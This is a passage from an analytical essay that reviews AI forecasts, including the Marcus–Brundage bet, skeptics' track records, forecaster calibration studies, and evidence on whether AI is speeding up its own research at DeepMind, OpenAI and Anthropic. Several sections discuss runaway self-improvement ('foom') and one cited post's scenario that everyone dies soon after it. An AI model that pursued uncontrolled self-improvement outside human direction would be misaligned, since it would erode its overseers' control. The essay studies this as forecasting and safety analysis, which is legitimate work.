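If AI can do at least eight of these, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if he is more than about 91% likely to win. According to a note added later, the odds reflect how sure Brundage was, and readers shouldn't infer Marcus's own confidence from them.

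The terms deal with several usual problems. A task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The AI may be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The two left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide, and may take months to do so.

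They changed the mathematics task after Daniel Litt raised concerns. The original wording covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. A proof often relies on results in other papers, which rely on still others, so an AI might have to translate a large part of a field into computer-checkable form to check one theorem. Under the revised terms, each proof may use only material already in computer-checkable libraries, or material the AI can connect to them by reading a limited number of extra pages.

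The AI must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. This is still demanding, since an AI that succeeded on each paper 95% of the time would pass the whole test only 36% of the time.

The bet is undecided, with nearly thirteen months left. Brundage can lose two tasks and still win, so he needs at least two of the four at the highest level. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that the mathematics task is within reach. But AI would also have to produce a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery, with little or no human involvement. Judges might disagree about whether any of this year's mathematics counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, which the terms don't define.

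Marcus separately predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI couldn't reliably do any of them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged the forecast correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. But this is weak evidence about who will win the bet, because Brundage could have been 95% sure of eight by 2027 and still expected four or fewer by 2025. Applying Habryka's test for empty predictions would mean asking who had forecast five or more that soon.

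Marcus also predicted that humanoid household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. That mostly looks right so far. People can rent Tau's cleaning robots, but human operators still do much of the work remotely.

### Three skeptics who explained why

Some skeptics in 2025 offered a theory of what AI lacked, which makes their mistakes more informative than a wrong guess about one task. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that language models would keep improving without becoming AGI. Ruthenis expected them to become reliable at particular kinds of work, mainly where a computer can check the answers, and to fail outside it. Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or to depend on people picking out the good ideas.

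Ruthenis expects something very close to foom, but from a different approach to AI than language models. The post predicts that someone will find such an approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will die less than a year later. This could happen even if Ruthenis is right about every limit of language models.

A reader asked Ruthenis for the easiest problem that AI was 95% certain not to solve by the end of 2025. Ruthenis named three:

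- consistently suggesting useful, non-obvious directions for Ruthenis's own research on the theory of intelligent agents
- playing games like Pokémon competently without training for them
- avoiding the whole class of silly mistakes that includes miscounting the letter r in "strawberry"

Ruthenis required the last two abilities to come only from larger models and from training on mathematics and programming. That makes them hard to check, since outsiders don't know everything a company trains its models on.

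Ruthenis then lowered the confidence from 95% to 76%. The 95% had assumed that the bear case was right, but Ruthenis was only 80% sure of that, and 80% of 95% is 76%. This mistake is easy to make because a person can be nearly certain what a theory implies while being less sure of the theory itself.

One reader objected that useful research suggestions practically require AGI, since most people couldn't make them either. Ruthenis replied that it shouldn't be so difficult for a person who had been forced to read a whole forum on the subject. Another reader complained that an AI that could complete Pokémon without practice, or do all programming, would already be practically AGI, so Ruthenis hadn't named any real intermediate steps. Pokémon turned out to be an intermediate step. Models still played it badly without special help late in 2025, so Ruthenis's prediction seems to have held, but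 they finished two of the games within the next six months, and hardly anybody took that as the arrival of AGI.

The bear case has done worse on mathematics. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics being "solved", but admitted in advance that if it did, the other predictions might no longer hold. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but the results of 2026 go far beyond the misleading discoveries that Ruthenis expected. If AI keeps solving major problems, the bear case's remaining predictions will carry much less weight, even by Ruthenis's own account.

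*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) gives a different reason for expecting a plateau. Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, which includes recall, arithmetic and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Good jokes and scientific breakthroughs need deep thinking, which Lunt believes language models are terrible at. Lunt classes Olympiad problems as shallow for an AI that has seen millions of similar ones.

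The explanation lies partly in how the models work. GPT-3 passed information through 96 layers to produce each token, so it could do only a limited number of steps before giving an answer. A model that reasons in writing can take more steps, but Lunt compares this to a person who gets ten seconds to think, writes down one word, and then forgets everything else. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because language models keep many of their internal results for earlier tokens and can use them to produce the next one. They can also abandon an approach in writing and try another, as Lunt acknowledges.

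Lunt made about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself, won't substantially speed up software projects, won't drive well enough to replace a car's owner, and won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". The last already looks wrong, at least if mathematics counts. The proof about matrix multiplication wasn't an accident, and it is hard to see how recall and routine logic could have produced an answer that so few experts expected. Lunt could still say that AI searched through far more possibilities than a person could, without human insight, but that would mean deep thinking is less necessary for breakthroughs than the theory assumed.

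Lunt expected AI to be able to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027. Lunt also thought AI would eventually be a major problem, and that being wrong about the date wouldn't change what people should do about safety.

The third skeptic works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. In 2025, this researcher suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory because models were overfitting to the tests. The researcher predicted that METR's measurements would show this before AI could do tasks that take people eight hours.

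By late 2025 the researcher thought the earlier view was not holding up well. Written reasoning had taken models further than expected, and companies seemed able to turn money into new abilities fairly consistently. The researcher concluded that progress was very hard to predict and that trying to do so was not very constructive, at least for them. They thought expertise in AIXI might help less than experience with actual models, and that hope might have made the obstacles look larger than they were. They also allowed that this change of mind might be premature, since AI had still produced few convincing original insights.

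METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours in February 2026. After seeing that score, the researcher conceded a bet on AI progress. The researcher had expected for months to lose but was still surprised, and now thought very short timelines were more likely than not.

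## Do forecasters expect too little of AI or too much?

A prediction that AI can't do something fails only when AI does it, so people who make such predictions and turn out to be wrong have, almost by definition, underestimated AI. To see whether people generally expect too little of AI, we need collections of forecasts that could have been wrong in either direction.

### Being wrong and being too sure

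Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, complains that people with confident opinions about AI keep them vague. Some say that AI can never reason, others that it will be as smart as a PhD, and neither claim is easy to refute. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) instead asks readers about 30 questions with checkable answers. Readers answer half of them with the probability that something will happen, and the rest with a range that they are 90% sure will contain the result. Carlini offers to email readers every January until 2030 to remind them of their answers.

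Answers like these let people check their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their results. Suppose a forecaster makes two lists like Ajeya Cotra's for 2026, one of five things AI will do and one of five it won't, and is 80% sure of each prediction. About eight of the ten predictions should be right. If only six are, the forecaster is probably too confident, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

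Four mistakes on the same list suggest that the forecaster expects too much or too little of AI, depending on the list. If there are two mistakes on each list, the forecaster is too sure but doesn't lean either way.

Early group forecasts about AI were badly calibrated. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The middle half of the group's range should have contained about eight of the results, but it contained two. If the questions were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 500 times. Those two questions were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which people can forecast fairly well by extending a trend.

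The funder Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed a larger set of forecasts that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, once 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Benchmark scores had probably risen faster than the forecasters expected. But some of their worst misses were on computing questions, because of a jump in chip prices that probably had more to do with the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining than with AI.

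### Predictions that people chose to post

Jessica Taylor's yearly reviews suggest instead that forecasters expect too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 forecasts about 2025, which Taylor collected mostly from social media. Nine overestimated AI, one was partly right, and Marcus's forecast about his bet was correct. Only Taylor's own prediction, about the word puzzle, underestimated AI.

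Some of the nine were far off. One person expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%. Another thought the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is a poor measure of who is doing the work.

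Taylor warns that the sample is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive things from AI. Someone who expects an ordinary year has little reason to post about it. Most of the 12 predictions also came without a probability, so they can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

One forecast that did have a probability gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Taylor correctly marked the forecast false. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof that Claude helped to find came less than eleven months after the deadline. The forecaster named the wrong company and year but had a much better idea of where AI was heading than most people did.

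### What 421 people expected of 2025

The forecasting group Sage avoided some of these problems by asking everyone in its survey the same questions. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Dean and Lifland 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting points include the scores OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open.

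| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple jobs on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
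| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI suggests that people underestimated the hacking scores partly because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

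The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

The biggest miss was annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), which was nearly twice the forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's number from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year is about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given forecasters only about $19 billion.

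Cotra came third of the 421 and made much the same mistake. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating nearly every benchmark score and greatly underestimating revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion against a reported $30.5 billion. The only benchmark Cotra didn't overestimate was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra had answered. Cotra got the revenue forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a little under four, though Cotra had at first wondered whether the error came from confusing the December rate with the total for 2025, which was about $17 billion. With the better starting figure, the same multiple gives about $24 billion, which is still too low.

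Forecasters underestimated how useful AI would be in 2025, at least if revenue is a fair measure of usefulness. The common claim that AI does better on tests than in real use would suggest the opposite error. The underestimate is more surprising because the respondents were hardly skeptics. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, and half of the respondents expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

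### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tests people who are less committed to the idea that AI will advance quickly. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened with AI:

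| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad, the experts' forecast was close to Christiano's 8% and well below Yudkowsky's 16%. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. They aren't, because better language models helped with all of them, but the MMLU score alone favors the experts by more than 3 to 1.

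The same people expected far too much of green technology, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology. For example, superforecasters thought machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts thought 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%. One active forecaster's *Personal forecasting retrospective* gives MATH as a reason for moving a median date for advanced AI earlier, to 2050.

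The institute now also runs a regular panel. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts answered its questions about AI in science (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). This happened in a little over a year, so the experts were right to think it more likely than not, but they had allowed fifteen years for it.

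In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. By May, therefore, AI had already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

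The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They expected this time horizon to grow about 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. But their median date for reaching eight hours, a further 2.4-fold increase, was 2030. Either they expected progress to slow abruptly in January 2027 or, more likely, they extended a trend to answer the near-term question and relied on intuition for the distant one.

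*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wide range of forecasters against the 18 months before October 2026. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he found that even the numbers in that article were too low. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts had underestimated it less. It was mostly only the leaders of AI companies who had expected too much. Their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

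The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress would take about 18 months. But most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

### Two skeptics' records

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who cofounded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has one of the longest public track records among skeptics. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year, so they are long-term predictions about what can't be done.

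Brooks's 2018 predictions have done well by his own grading. In the fifth review, Brooks (2023) counted 14 predictions as accurate and one as too pessimistic. Three years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven more, some up to 18 months early, leaving 19 to grade.

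Robots have progressed more slowly than even Brooks expected. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He now says nobody has convincingly demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks. He also predicted that no robot would carry packages from a van to inside a front door before 2028, and he sees little progress on that since a carmaker's promotional film in 2019.

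The scoring is generous in places. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as accurate however late the thing arrives, even if it never does. Brooks partly corrects for this. A prediction that freeways wouldn't have special lanes for driverless cars before 2021 was technically right, but Brooks re-marked it as too optimistic because nobody was building any.

Predictions about driverless taxis are harder to grade. Brooks predicted that no such service would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this now, but Brooks doesn't count it because remote staff can tell the cars what to do when they get stuck. He does count services with remote staff when grading another prediction, that 50 large US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. That prediction looks likely to hold anyway, since Waymo expected to be in only about ten major cities by the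 end of 2026. But if Brooks applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, it would probably already be wrong.

Brooks also takes credit for predicting that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, which he says was language models. Language models are a kind of deep learning, so a stricter judge would mark the prediction wrong.

Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is a bubble, has a much worse record. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed it in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, read or skimmed the original posts, and removed predictions that were untestable or bound to come true. Luu found that nearly all the remaining predictions were wrong, and so was the reasoning behind them.

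In November 2024, for instance, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron thought in 2024 that AI would never make things up less often than it already did, which would have kept AI at about its 2024 level.

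Luu objects to Zitron's confidence as much as to the mistakes. Zitron doesn't give probabilities, but a person who calls a forecast absurd is claiming to be nearly certain, and should almost never be wrong about such claims.

Luu also explains why it was right to exclude the safe predictions. Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which was almost bound to be true of a company that spends more than it earns. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Ten wrong predictions made with near-certainty score about 1. Adding 90 near-certain truisms improves the score to about 0.1 without providing any more information about AI.

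The review isn't a random sample, and Luu is openly exasperated and expects it to contain errors. One entry changed after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant a different model. But some of the clearest failed predictions are about revenue and user numbers, which don't depend on Luu's judgment. Many of the predictions are about business, so they are a poor test of what AI can do.

Other skeptics have changed their minds in public. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which was probably true then. He suspected that language models might be the wrong tool because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) dropped that explanation because AI was solving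 important open problems in mathematics. At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest. De Neufville now works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system, but the contest rankings are public.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from who is forecasting. Taylor's sample contains people who wanted to announce something dramatic, while some tournament forecasters have done well by assuming that dramatic things rarely happen. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks that strong positions attract more attention and that people gradually become committed to them. That would push both enthusiasts and skeptics toward overly extreme predictions.

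The answer also depends on the subject. Brooks and Todd can both be right, because Brooks mostly grades forecasts about robots and cars and Todd mostly grades those about software, which developers can test much faster. Revenue depends on how many people find AI worth paying for, and in 2025 forecasters had only a few years of figures to go on.

Many forecasts that expected too much of AI were wrong only about when an ability would arrive. So a yearly review can find that most predictions were too optimistic, while a review of several years finds that most people were too pessimistic. Someone who predicts an ability for 2025 that arrives in 2026 fails the yearly review, but is much closer than someone who predicted it for 2040.

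*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which reviews the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, points out that any scorecard favors concrete, numerical claims, which are easier to grade, over strategic ones that may matter more.

A good record on such claims is weak evidence of being right about foom. In the institute's tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions barely correlated with people's estimates of the long-run risks, including the risk from AI. In the Sage survey, people who expected machines to surpass them at everything by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

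### Choosing a limit for the coming year

The current trend is a good starting point for predicting what AI will still fail at in a year. In the tournament, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend both did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. For AI software, extending the trend has been more accurate since 2021 than assuming no change. Asking several people separately and taking the median also helps. In the tournament, this improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster above roughly five-sixths of the others.

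Keeping separate records for different subjects also helps. Suppose a skeptic has made 20 predictions at 90% confidence that AI would fail at something, and 14 (70%) were right. That looks like ordinary overconfidence. But if six of the 12 predictions about software were right, and all eight about robots were, the skeptic should lower the next 90% prediction about software to something closer to 50% and keep the next one about robots at 90%.

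The skeptic should be especially careful about naming a software task that AI companies are already working on and that AI can partly do. A task that requires a robot to work unsupervised in strangers' homes is a much safer choice for a one-year prediction. Predicting that customers will refuse to pay for AI is riskier than it sounds, since even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue by almost half.

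Sometimes it is best not to make a prediction. At the end of 2017, when a bitcoin cost about $14,000, Brooks nearly predicted a date by which the price would fall to $200. Brooks thought the price was insane, but then realized that this was a reason not to trust any forecast of it, and left the prediction out.

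## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. But the best estimate is that progress there is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, and people still direct the work.

An acceleration is evidence about foom only if AI's own research caused it. Progress also speeds up when companies buy more chips, spend more money or find a better way to train models. But a steady rate of progress doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without extra effort, and AI's help might be just enough to keep it steady. We need to compare the current rate with how fast AI would be improving now without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

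### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research at the company, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the whole process from end to end.

*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports figures for September. AI did most of the writing in 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI reported a similar share of AI-written code, between 80 and 90%.

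Neither of DeepMind's percentages measures the pace of research. The 88.1% includes changes for which a person typed three short instructions, so it doesn't mean that people did 88.1% of the work. Nor does the 91.3% mean that engineers get eleven times as much done. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected more broadly that AI changes which work a company does. A team might build ten extra charts because they now take almost no effort, which would raise AI's share of the work without getting the team's main project finished any sooner.

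DeepMind's internal index of AI capability is better evidence, because it tracks results. Decrypt reported in October that the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, a much faster schedule than before. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said people would keep overseeing it.

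Both accounts can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, and the October report also found that AI was doing part of that work. This help could be a major reason the index keeps rising, even if it hasn't made the index rise faster. The pace may also have changed since the report. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of that, though, because the models differ partly in how they trade speed for depth.

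Both accounts also fit the company's incentives, which are to find little danger in a safety report and to sound ahead of its rivals in an interview about new products. The safety report deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated, because the company measured the rate. Kavukcuoglu named a cause, but coverage of the interview gives no figure for how much it contributed.

### OpenAI's agents and their supervisors

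OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular, describes a research organization that changed a great deal within a few months. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day that people worked, AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked.

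Eight hours of an agent's work may not be as useful as eight hours of a researcher's, and OpenAI expects research to speed up less than these figures might suggest. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. But the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to AI.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Researchers also asked each other for help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

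The agents still needed a lot of supervision. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

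In August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers quickly made up for about 85% of the drop with experiments on other models. They apparently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, which fits the argument that a shortage of computing power would hold back a software intelligence explosion.

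OpenAI adds that many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Such impressions can be badly wrong, as METR found in its study *Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterward believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

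That slowdown is a poor guide to late 2026, because the tools have improved greatly and the programmers were experts working on code they knew unusually well. Still, the gap between what they believed and what METR measured is a good reason not to rely on staff impressions.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR has since studied the pace of progress at an entire company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, it examined internal data and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

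METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speedup by October. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

This evidence comes closest so far to showing that AI's own research has raised the rate of progress, but it is an estimate for one company and covers the kind of task at which AI has been improving fastest. That may partly explain why METR found an acceleration and DeepMind didn't. Anthropic's models may also be more useful to its researchers than DeepMind's models are to theirs.

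A runaway needs each improvement to bring the next one sooner (r > 1), so doubling the pace once isn't enough. If the pace now stays at twice its old level, AI will reach any given ability sooner, but there will be no foom. METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers did report "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that the company is delegating more and more of the work to AI, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. It adds that AI reaching that point isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

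There was also an earlier acceleration with a different explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started building models that reason at length and doing more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the speedup at Anthropic comes on top of the earlier one. But if a new training method could nearly double the pace in 2024, another might have contributed to the latest rise.

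METR's time horizons also suggest faster progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and METR measures length by paying programmers to do the tasks and timing them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that take around three hours.

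Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is two doublings in six months, more than twice the average pace since 2019, but the estimate is so uncertain that the doubling time could be anywhere from about six weeks to eight months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that same month that some of the extraordinary progress in software had happened only in the past few months. Even a precise time horizon wouldn't show how much of that progress was due to AI's own work.

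### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Even if chips are scarce, AI could speed up research a great deal by getting more out of each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well it does this using eight AI research tasks they created, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The first model interprets the result and decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same limits and coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for the models.

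If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

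The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Measured against the experts, they have doubled about every 14.6 months for the whole period. For example, an expert might get 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and spend another 20 hours on the rest. A model that is only about 5% better after 20 hours has matched the expert's final score in half the time, so it gets a multiplier of 2. The rapid doubling of the multiplier therefore doesn't mean that AI's discoveries are improving at the same rate. But saving chip time is still very valuable to a company that has too few chips.

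Using the same coding agent throughout makes the comparison fairer, because a model can't win just by being a better programmer. But the test doesn't measure how much stronger coding skills help with research, or how well Opus 5.5 would do if it wrote and debugged its own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn did test Opus 4.8 both ways. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did everything itself and 0.84 when it worked through a separate coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error. Using a separate agent may have been harder on the human experts, who were used to reading their own code but had to rely on reports.

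The tasks are also much tidier than research at an AI company. Someone has already chosen the problem, there is a clear score, and the researcher runs one experiment at a time on one chip. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

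None of the 540 official submissions by models that Jaffe and Sherburn examined had a major component new to the research literature. They were mostly standard recipes with better settings, or new combinations of known methods. None of the human experts' official submissions had a new component either, so the lack of invention doesn't distinguish AI from people on these tasks. That limits how far a foom skeptic could use the result as a sign that AI can't supply the new ideas a runaway would need.

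Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to see what it would mean if it continued. The probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to make AI research accelerate by itself rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend on one chip carries over to huge data centers, and that untested skills, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast.

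They also applied the trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. When the model accounts for better choice of experiments, the loop sustains itself under most of its assumptions, but only if AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop can sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and it can't at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

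### Scoring the predictions about automated research

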